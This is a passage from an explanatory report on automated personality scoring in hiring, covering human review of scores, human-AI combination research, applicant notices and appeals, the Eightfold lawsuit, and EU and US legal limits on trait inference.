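If a wrongful rejection is as bad as an unnecessary interview, review by these reviewers reduces the total number of errors only if more than one score in seven is wrong. If only 2% of scores were wrong, a wrongful rejection would have to be more than eight times as bad as an unnecessary interview for the review to do more good than harm. This is another reason to send reviewers the files with a known cause for doubt, where errors are more common.

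Helping reviewers tell good scores from bad ones is far more valuable than making them more lenient or stricter. The employer might tell its reviewers to override more readily, since wrongful rejections are the worse mistake. With the usual bell-curve assumptions, though, the best threshold for reviewers with a d′ of 1.1 would lower the cost only from 130 to about 126. If better training or clearer recordings raised their d′ to 2, the cost could fall to about 73.

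Another option is to add a second reviewer, which the European Union paper recommends for critical decisions as the "four-eyes principle". Suppose two equally skilled reviewers judge every file, neither knows what the other decided, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to an override, the number of errors drops to about 37, but they rescue fewer than four of the 40 people. If either can override alone, they rescue about 20 but add about 35 unnecessary interviews. If a wrongful rejection counts as four times as bad as an unnecessary interview, letting either reviewer override is clearly better, with a weighted error total of about 114. In practice, two reviewers with the same training will often miss the same faults, so the benefit would be smaller, and the review takes twice as long.

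### Combining people and AI

The reviewers in the planted-error test made a fairly accurate set of scores slightly less accurate, which experiments suggest is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

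People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One study in the analysis found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

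Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but results with generative AI have so far been similar. For a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, so individual figures may contain mistakes, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the overall finding more credible.

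Results vary widely around these averages. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71% correctly, yet people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People can therefore improve on the results of a model that outperforms them, at least when they can work through a problem with it.

The meta-analyses add to the case against letting hiring managers override scores at will, since the AI in the Monash experiment predicted somewhat better than the recruiters. But the experiments they cover measured task performance, such as accuracy, speed or quality, and most didn't measure whether anyone prevented a particular harm. An employer that must keep a person in charge for legal or moral reasons can't use the AI alone, so the comparison between people working with AI and people working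 alone matters more to it.

The update also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, which offers some support for dividing the work instead of having people repeat what the AI has done. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, with no significant benefit. But the finding is consistent with having reviewers look for faulty transcripts and missing adjustments, which the scoring system can't detect.

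Telling people the right answer after each case may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions with this kind of feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference.

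Reviewers in hiring get very poor feedback on their decisions. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a rejection never sees that applicant again, and she may wait a year to learn how the people she reinstated turned out. Planted errors can provide some of the missing feedback, because the employer knows the right answer and can tell her the same day. The employer should play her the passages she missed, and vary the faults so that she doesn't learn to look only for bad microphones. If the reviewers who caught 12 of the 40 errors learned to catch 20, while still overriding 18 sound scores, 38 errors would remain instead of 46. Review would then reduce the total from the original 40, even with both kinds of error counted equally.

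## Telling people about the score and correcting it

Planted errors train reviewers to find faults that the employer has already thought of, but some faults only the applicant can notice. Suppose the interview software stops recording after one minute in one version of a web browser, although the instructions allowed two. An applicant's answer is cut off before she describes helping a colleague. The sound is clear and the transcript matches it, so even a careful reviewer may conclude that she is curt. She could explain what happened, but she won't think to do so if the rejection letter doesn't tell her that she was scored as curt.

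### What to tell people

An applicant needs information at two points. Before the interview, she needs to know that software will score her, and for what, so that she can ask for captions or another format. If the score then puts her below the cut-off, she needs a second notice while the employer can still change its mind. For the applicant who scored 46, it could read:

> You scored 46 out of 100 for cooperativeness, meaning willingness to help colleagues when it takes up your time. Software calculated this score from the attached transcript of your six answers. It did not use your face or voice. We do not advance applicants who score below 50 unless a reviewer sets the score aside. If the transcript is wrong, or anything affected your interview, you can reply by 14 March and a person who has not seen your score will assess you again.

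The notice states which trait was scored, what data was used, how the score affects the decision and how to get another assessment. Laws tend to require less. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a notice when hiring technology interacts directly with applicants. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), that notice must give the product's trade name, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses them, and the employer's contact details. An applicant could receive all of this without learning her score or that she could object to it.

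An honest notice would also state how weak the score is. Under the earlier assumptions, about half of the people who score 46 belong in the more cooperative group. Few employers will want to include this in a rejection letter, but applicants who don't know it may take the score far too seriously.

### Why a trait label is hard to dispute

Someone whose credit report shows a debt she has paid can send the receipt, but no similar document can prove that she is cooperative. If she disputes a low cooperativeness score by describing times when she helped people, the employer can reply that the score reflects her general tendency. Objecting may also count against her if a reviewer takes an angry email as confirmation of the score.

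In a related case, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his script from an exam he had failed. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, which people generally have a right to see. It added that candidates can't use the right to correct personal data to fix wrong answers afterwards, but could use it if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts. By the same reasoning, an applicant could insist that the employer restore a missing "not" to her transcript, but probably couldn't insist that it change her score from 46 to 60.

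Disputing the label directly is therefore usually a poor strategy. An applicant has a better chance if she can show that the input was faulty, that the employer overlooked relevant evidence, or that the trait has little to do with the job. A good notice gives her enough information to make any of these arguments.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

In the United States, a lawsuit is testing whether an old law on credit reports already gives job applicants the right to be told about their scores and to have them corrected. Eightfold AI sells software that rates how well applicants match a job, and its customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California on 20 January 2026.

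According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Eightfold combines the application with information from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub to infer the applicant's personality and future, then gives the employer a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. The complaint also alleges that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, adds that the software labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. Akin states this as fact, but it should be treated as an allegation.

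Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management and applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025. Bhaumik says she received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying for a job in responsible AI. Neither points to a particular mistake in what Eightfold held about her, so the complaint is not evidence that either woman's score was wrong. They could hardly point to one without having seen their reports, and the point of the lawsuit is that they should have been able to see them.

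The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers more than credit. It defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and helps someone decide about credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. Kistler and Bhaumik quote a 1969 Senate report's warning that someone who doesn't know a report led to his rejection has no chance to "tell his side of the story".

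Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that, if the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, an employer must tell applicants in a standalone document that it will obtain a report. The employer also needs their authorisation. Before it rejects an applicant because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights. The agency that produced the report must investigate anything she disputes. As the National Law Review points out, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the algorithm was biased, and damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One such violation for each of 2,400 applicants would cost between $240,000 and $2.4 million.

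Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July, MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reported that the company also argues it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, takes a similar view, comparing such platforms to database software, whose maker doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it.

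The comparison works for software that only stores what an employer enters, but it is less convincing for a service that scores applicants with a model trained on other employers' hiring records. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, advised that a developer could be covered if its scores drew on data from anyone other than the employer receiving them. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the Act hasn't changed, so the court can still reach the same conclusion.

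Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case some weeks later. At that point, no court had decided whether the Act covers the scores or whether the allegations are true. Letting the case continue would not establish that Eightfold did what the plaintiffs say, because courts generally assume that the alleged facts are true when they decide a motion to dismiss.

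A win for the plaintiffs might also give applicants less than they hope. The Act lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" from someone who asks for her file, so the copy of the report that an employer must give her before rejecting her is more useful than the file. And a win might not help the invented employer's applicants at all, because its vendor scores recordings they made for that employer, which looks much less like compiling a dossier.

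### Rights in Europe, California and Illinois

| Law | Applies to hiring scores from | What applicants can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | A copy of their data, including the score, and stronger rights against solely automated decisions | The stronger rights fall away if a person genuinely decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably 2 December 2027 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision |
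| California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation on request, and sometimes an opt-out or appeal | No rights if a person is genuinely involved, and a broad exception for hiring |
| Illinois video interview law | 1 January 2020 | Notice, a general explanation, a choice whether to consent, and deletion on request | No right to see or challenge the score |

The GDPR currently gives people the most rights to learn about a score and correct it. Anyone can ask an employer for their personal data and have errors corrected, and where Article 22 applies they can also contest the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what information people can expect about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, and the Court ruled that the company that assessed her credit had to explain the procedure and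 principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. That could mean telling the applicant who scored 46 that the corrected fourth answer alone would have raised her average to about 51.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice, so it would help an applicant whom a manager rejected after looking at the score. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk hiring systems to 2 December 2027, an applicant rejected today probably can't rely on Article 86. Article 86 and the oversight duties might not apply to systems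 already in use by then.

California's privacy agency has issued rules for larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This rewards employers for proper review, but oddly, applicants may lose their right to know about the score just because someone reviewed it.

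Where the rules do apply, an employer must offer an opt-out or document why an exception covers it, according to Epstein Becker Green. One exception is for employers that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another is for hiring systems that only assess someone's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. This second exception depends heavily on what it means for a system to "work". An employer might say that a correlation of 0.30 is enough, and its applicants would then have neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

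Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act fits the running example best, though only for jobs based in the state. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse their videos, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The employer must also delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Deletion protects the applicant's privacy, but if she requests it before she appeals, she loses the best evidence of a transcription error, so the employer should warn her first.

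Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has required employers to give notice whenever they use AI in decisions such as hiring or firing. The state proposed rules in May on what the notice should contain, then withdrew them on 2 June.

### How often people appeal

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often job applicants contest automated scores, or how often they succeed. Evidence from other sectors suggests that few people appeal unless someone helps them, and that those who appeal often win.

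In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and roughly four in five of those who filed disputes got at least one report changed. The health-policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

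Many of the insurance refusals weren't automated, and both kinds of dispute usually involve records that somebody can check, so success rates for trait scores could easily be lower. We also can't infer that 82% of all the refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The low appeal rate is more relevant to hiring, where applying elsewhere often takes a rejected applicant less effort than appealing. The 5% assumed earlier for the invented employer is only a guess, but an employer can't treat silence from the other 95% as agreement.

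### A correction procedure for the running example

The hypothetical employer sends its 1,008 provisional rejections on a Monday and gives applicants ten days to reply by email or phone. It then decides each case within ten working days, and keeps places open in the next round until it has answered everyone. The legal deadlines are too long for this purpose, because someone else may have the job before they expire. The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request, the FCRA generally gives agencies 30 days to investigate a dispute, and California allows 45 days to answer a request for information.

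One staff member receives the requests and prepares a file for a new reviewer. She removes the score, the first reviewer's decision and any angry remarks about the company. She also mixes in some files from applicants who advanced, as in the first review.

The applicant can correct her transcript, explain what went wrong, answer a new question or offer a reference from someone who has worked with her. Even modest evidence can outweigh the original score. Suppose a structured reference is only as accurate as the software, correlating 0.30 with true cooperativeness, and its errors are unrelated to the software's. If the applicant who scored 46 gets a reference one standard deviation above average, her chance of belonging to the more cooperative group rises from about 51% to 63%. The employer has to ask the referee specific questions and allow for applicants choosing people who like them.

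Running a new recording through the same software is a much weaker remedy. Hickman and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.50 between scores from two interviews. If all 1,008 rejected applicants recorded again, about 390 would reach 50 even though nobody had become more cooperative. About 56% of them would belong in the more cooperative group, which is better than the 47% among all rejected applicants but no better than choosing from the original 2,400 by lottery. If the first recording was faulty, the employer should discard its score. If it was sound, the reviewer should consider both recordings, so that a review isn't just a second chance at a lucky score.

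The employer's reply should address what the applicant said. A letter might read, "We accept that the recording stopped after one minute. We have disregarded the score, and your new answers show that you helped a colleague finish his work, so we are inviting you to the next round." A refusal should also address what the applicant said. If her reference praises only her punctuality, the employer can explain that punctuality isn't what it means by cooperativeness, so she can judge whether that is fair.

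Finally, the employer looks for other applicants affected by the same fault. Its logs show that 60 applicants used the faulty browser version and that the employer rejected 34 of them. If only 5% of rejected applicants ask for a review, about two of the 34 will have reported the fault. The employer should offer all 34 a new interview and tell the vendor, whose other clients may have the same fault. The employer also has to correct any stored copies of the scores, in case the vendor reuses them for other applications, as pymetrics did.

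### Gaming and the burden on applicants

If applicants know that the employer wants cooperative people, some will prepare stories about helping colleagues, and some of the stories will be false. Keeping the trait secret doesn't prevent this problem, because most people can guess that an employer likes cooperation, and those who can afford interview coaching will learn which answers score well. The employer can publish the trait and the behaviour it looks for without publishing how much weight the model gives to particular words. Reviewers can also ask follow-up questions, such as what the colleague was stuck on and what happened afterwards, which are harder to answer about an invented event.

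A correction also takes longer than an ordinary review. If each request takes 45 minutes, 50 requests will take about 38 hours, and about 270 would take as long as watching the recordings of all 1,008 rejected applicants. An employer that expects that many requests should review more files before it sends any notices.

An applicant with two jobs and little confidence in English will find it harder to write a persuasive objection than a native speaker with more free time, even though transcription errors are more likely to have affected her score. Asking for a reference can also reveal to her current boss that she is looking for another job. The employer should therefore make references optional, offer help by phone and compare how often different groups ask for reviews. It shouldn't require proof of a bereavement or an illness before offering a new interview. If the employer can confirm a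 fault from its own logs, such as a recording that stopped early, the applicant should only have to say "it cut me off" to start the check.

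## Deciding where automation should stop

A new interview can help an applicant whose recording stopped early, but not one who objects to the employer scoring her character at all. If she is right, accurate transcripts and quick appeals improve how the scoring is carried out but don't justify it.

An institution can set any of four limits, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Limit | What it allows | What it would mean for the cooperativeness score |
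|---|---|---|
| No inference | Nobody produces the score | The employer doesn't use the software |
| No individual decisions | Research, group averages, or feedback that only the person sees | The employer compares average scores from two versions of a question |
| Advice only | A person decides, with the score as one piece of evidence | A reviewer rates the answers and then sees the score |
| Automatic with appeal | The score decides unless someone objects | Everyone below 50 gets a rejection and can ask for a review |

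Arguments for stopping automation early don't all support the same limit. For example, if people's characters change, that is a good reason to delete old scores but a poor reason never to score anyone.

### Traits that the data can't reveal

If nothing connects the data to the trait, the system should not infer the trait at all, because later safeguards are useless. A reviewer who sees a meaningless score either ignores it, in which case the employer has wasted its money, or lets it sway her, which makes her decision worse.

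This argument applies only to a particular trait and a particular kind of data. A score that correlates at 0.30 with cooperativeness is a poor guide to one applicant. But if its errors don't differ between two companies, it could show fairly reliably that 1,000 staff at one are, on average, half a standard deviation more cooperative than 1,000 at the other. Weak validity is therefore a reason not to use a score in decisions about individuals, and only a complete lack of validity is a reason not to calculate it.

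### Faces and physiognomy

Physiognomy is the old practice of reading character from the body, especially the face. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable in the eighteenth century. In the nineteenth century, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by features such as their jaws. Others used similar ideas to rank races.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson argue that software is reviving physiognomy. They apply the title's term to systems that infer or rank people's character, abilities or prospects from physical or behavioural characteristics. They want legislators to restrict these systems through consumer protection, biometric privacy and civil rights law.

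*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane, 2024) explains how a discredited idea can look like a new discovery. Researchers train a model on photographs with labels such as "criminal" and, when it predicts the labels, conclude that the face reveals the person's nature, although the model may have learned something else. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a model could separate ID photographs of convicted criminals from those of other men with nearly 90% accuracy. Critics pointed out that in the published examples, the other men seemed to be smiling slightly and wore white collars.

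The charge has a factual part and a moral part. The factual part is strong against products that claim to read character from a face, since pictures add little to interview scores. Photographs do contain some information about personality. Kachur and colleagues (2020) estimated the Big Five from photographs that volunteers supplied, and the estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.24 on average. But people choose how to pose and which pictures to send, so this result doesn't show that facial structure reveals character.

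The moral objection is that judging someone's character by her body is degrading even when the judgement is correct. Employers already select on traits people didn't choose, such as quickness with numbers, but a numeracy test lets an applicant show that she can do the work, and a face-based score does not. She can dispute the score only by saying that her face misrepresents her character. That means contesting the whole method, which no reviewer has the authority to abandon.

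Stark and Hutson's definition seems too broad, because "behavioural characteristics" could include what someone says in an interview. Inferring cooperativeness from a person's account of helping a colleague may be inaccurate, but it is based on something the person did. The evidence for inferring character from faces is poor and the potential for insult is large, so institutions shouldn't do it when making decisions about people. Psychologists can still study how faces affect first impressions, because that research is about the people doing the judging.

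### Character, change and surveillance

An employer that dismisses someone for shouting at a colleague is responding to an act she could have avoided. If it dismisses her because software rates her as disagreeable, it punishes her for a disposition that she may never have acted on and can't easily change.

This objection is very strong against dismissal, fines and detention, which normally require evidence of what someone did. It is weaker in hiring, because rejecting an applicant isn't a punishment and references also describe traits, such as helpfulness. Employers also know much less about what applicants have done than about the conduct of their own staff. A reasonable rule is that an institution shouldn't use an inferred trait when it has, or could easily get, evidence of the conduct itself. For current employees, this rule nearly always excludes individual decisions based on trait scores.

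People can also change. Roberts and colleagues (2017) combined 207 studies of therapy and other interventions and found that measured personality traits shifted by 0.37 standard deviations on average, over about 24 weeks. Many participants were in treatment for problems such as anxiety, so the figure is weak evidence of how much an ordinary applicant changes in a year. Scores on personality questionnaires are also fairly stable over several years. The possibility of change is still a reason to set an expiry date and reassess the person, especially where a decision could last for decades.

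Monitoring can change behaviour before anyone makes a decision. Workers who know that software counts "please" will say it more often, even to customers who just want their food. Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it did increase stress. Having a manager review the scores wouldn't prevent these effects, because staff would still know they were being monitored, and this is an argument against collecting the data.

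When employers share a system, one mistake can count against the same applicant many times, as the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data suggest. This is a reason to limit the storing and sharing of scores, but it doesn't show that any one employer should stop using scores.

### The case against predictive optimisation

A broader objection is to making decisions about people by predicting their futures at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight important ones, including HireVue and COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending.

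Their objections follow the steps of building and using such a system:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city, but extra teaching would help only the first.
2. The system predicts something measurable in place of what the institution cares about, such as arrests in place of crimes.
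3. The people in the training data differ from the people it judges.
4. Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
5. When groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated score generally can't also give them equal rates of false alarms.
6. Explaining decisions and hearing appeals properly uses up much of the money that automation saved.
7. People learn to produce whatever the system rewards.

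Wang and colleagues' first objection, and the most distinctive, is that social decisions usually affect the outcome being predicted. A high bail amount, set because someone seems likely to reoffend, can itself make her more likely to reoffend. They are replying to economists who favour prediction and give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

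In one thought experiment, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but then families move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores, teenagers who pass start to drive less carefully, and other children bully those who fail. An age limit is cruder, but everyone can understand it and plan around it.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven problems in all eight systems. For HireVue, the evidence was concrete for three problems and partial for four. These findings are less decisive than they sound, because "partial" includes evidence from similar systems and the researchers' own reasoning, and because they chose the objections while they were choosing the cases. Their conclusion is more moderate than the paper's title. They call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning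 that developers must justify each one and critics don't have to prove harm every time. They accept that the verdict changes when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

The hypothetical employer's system may not count as predictive optimisation. If it learned from trained raters' scores, it imitates human judgement rather than predicting a future event. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate category, in which systems inherit the faults of human judges except their inconsistency. The objection that the system optimises for the wrong future outcome would then not apply, but most of the others would, because a rater's impression isn't the same as cooperation at work and applicants can rehearse.

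One of their proposed alternatives is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. Suppose the employer used the scores only to reject the lowest tenth, then drew lots among the rest until it had turned away 1,008 people in total. It would wrongly reject about 550 of its more cooperative applicants, compared with 470 if it used only the scores and 585 if it used only a lottery. The employer would make about 80 more mistakes than with the scores alone, but 768 people would learn that they had lost a draw, which is better than hearing that they aren't cooperative enough, and they could expect better luck elsewhere.

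Some of this debate has since shifted from whether to predict to how to judge the results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), whose many authors include all four critics, argues that researchers should evaluate a system as a change in policy, including the decisions people make with it and what happens afterwards. For the employer, this would mean running a trial to compare whom it hires with and without the score, and how those people do in the job.

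### When oversight legitimises a flawed system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green argues that adding a human reviewer to an automated system can be worse than either banning the system or letting it decide. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

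Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them, as experiments on automation bias suggest, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected. Once the law makes a human reviewer the safeguard, an agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the reviewer. If the tool then does harm, the vendor can say it only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official who followed it. Rules against "solely" automated decisions are especially easy to avoid, since an agency can add a nominal human step.

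Eric Loomis objected that the Wisconsin judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a COMPAS score whose calculation the company kept secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed such scores at sentencing, provided they weren't the deciding factor and judges received written warnings about their limits. The judge's discretion thus helped make a secret calculation acceptable to the court, though nobody had shown that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

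Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Human review can correct faults in particular cases, but it can't supply validity that the tool never had. Allegheny County's hotline staff resisted some wrong scores, and a reviewer with a recording can notice that a transcript left out a "not". An employer should establish that the score measures something, and test whether its reviewers catch planted errors, before it relies on "advice only" as a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They leave open what should happen when effective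 oversight is impossible, but the sensible answer is not to use the system for that decision.

Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. For private employers, the nearest equivalent is approval by the workforce. In Germany, elected works councils have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Job applicants have no such representatives, so they depend more on the law.

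### The case for wider automation

The alternative to a trait score is often a recruiter who skims a CV. Critics sometimes compare the scores with an hour-long interview by someone careful and unprejudiced, but few applicants get one. The earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white names. An automated system at least applies the same calculation to everyone, and an auditor can rerun it with one detail changed.

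Automation can also give people a hearing they wouldn't otherwise get. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) report a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12% and the share of applicants still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Of the applicants offered a choice, 78% chose the AI.

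The results are impressive, but in every group human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire. The experiment supports automating the conversation, though it didn't test automatic scoring or rejection.

Employers can take more advantage of cheap scores by using them to award extra interviews. Suppose recruiters choose 300 of 2,400 applicants to interview, using only their CVs. The employer then uses software to award another 105 interviews to the top-scoring 5% of the remaining 2,100. If the score correlates at 0.30 with cooperativeness, and cooperativeness can't be judged from the CVs, about 84 of the 105 will belong in the more cooperative group, compared with 61 if the employer picked them by lottery. This seems a good use of a weak measurement, and it needs no reviewer as long as the interviews are additional, because nobody loses a place to the score.

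The same score is much harder to defend as a reason to reject people. Consistency is good only if the rule is decent, and a model that marks down modest people will do so every time. Prejudice among recruiters is a strong reason to change how they work, for instance by hiding applicants' names, but it doesn't show that cooperativeness scores are the best replacement.

### What the European Union forbids

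Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, and the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems didn't affect these bans. Companies that violate Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. If the invented employer sold its cooperativeness scores to landlords, who then refused tenants, that would be close to a standard example of social scoring. Using a job interview to decide who gets that same job probably isn't social scoring.

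Another ban covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. It doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" describes how the institution makes the decision, so the article does not apply when a person genuinely decides. In this part of the AI Act, the word describes the evidence. A prediction based only on personality is still based only on personality after a police officer carefully reviews it. Evidence that the person being assessed did something would change the result.

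The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 apply the ban to systems used on job applicants, but limit it to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. Software that detects anger in the wording of an email is therefore not banned. Software that infers agreeableness from a face without first inferring an emotion also appears to fall outside the ban. That exclusion is hard to justify, because the science behind such software is no better than the science behind emotion inference. None of these bans forbids personality inference in itself.

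### California's new laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 into law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier because he thought it too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the new laws as banning employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The enacted text, on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), is narrower. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employee must receive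 written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them.

A serious weakness of the corroboration rule is that the reviewer may use the data that produced the output, as well as other evidence such as work product or interviews with witnesses. A manager could "corroborate" a low score by reading the same faulty transcript. The penalty is $500 per violation. More usefully, once someone shows that an employer used a system for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

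The law's limits on discipline don't extend to hiring, so they don't protect the invented employer's applicants. Legislators also dropped the bill's most ambitious provision. Senator Jerry McNerney's office said in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* that the bill would prohibit systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. A California State Assembly analysis of a later draft also described a ban on certain systems that attempt to predict workers' behaviour. The final text bars employers from inferring protected characteristics, and from predicting and punishing workers' use of their legal rights, but it does not generally ban predicting behaviour. In effect, legislators went from banning some predictions to requiring that systems only advise on some decisions.

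A companion law, AB 1883, is stricter about emotions. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The definition includes tools that collect communications, so the law may cover written messages that the EU's ban leaves out. It makes exceptions for safety and for some aviation and defence work.

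| Rule | Does a human decision-maker change the legal result? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if she genuinely considers the case and can change the outcome |
| AI Act, social scoring | No, if the score still leads to the prohibited treatment |
| AI Act, crime prediction | Only if her assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| AI Act, emotion inference | No |
| California SB 947 | Yes, if she corroborates a decision to discipline or dismiss |
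| California AB 1883 | No |

### Five cases

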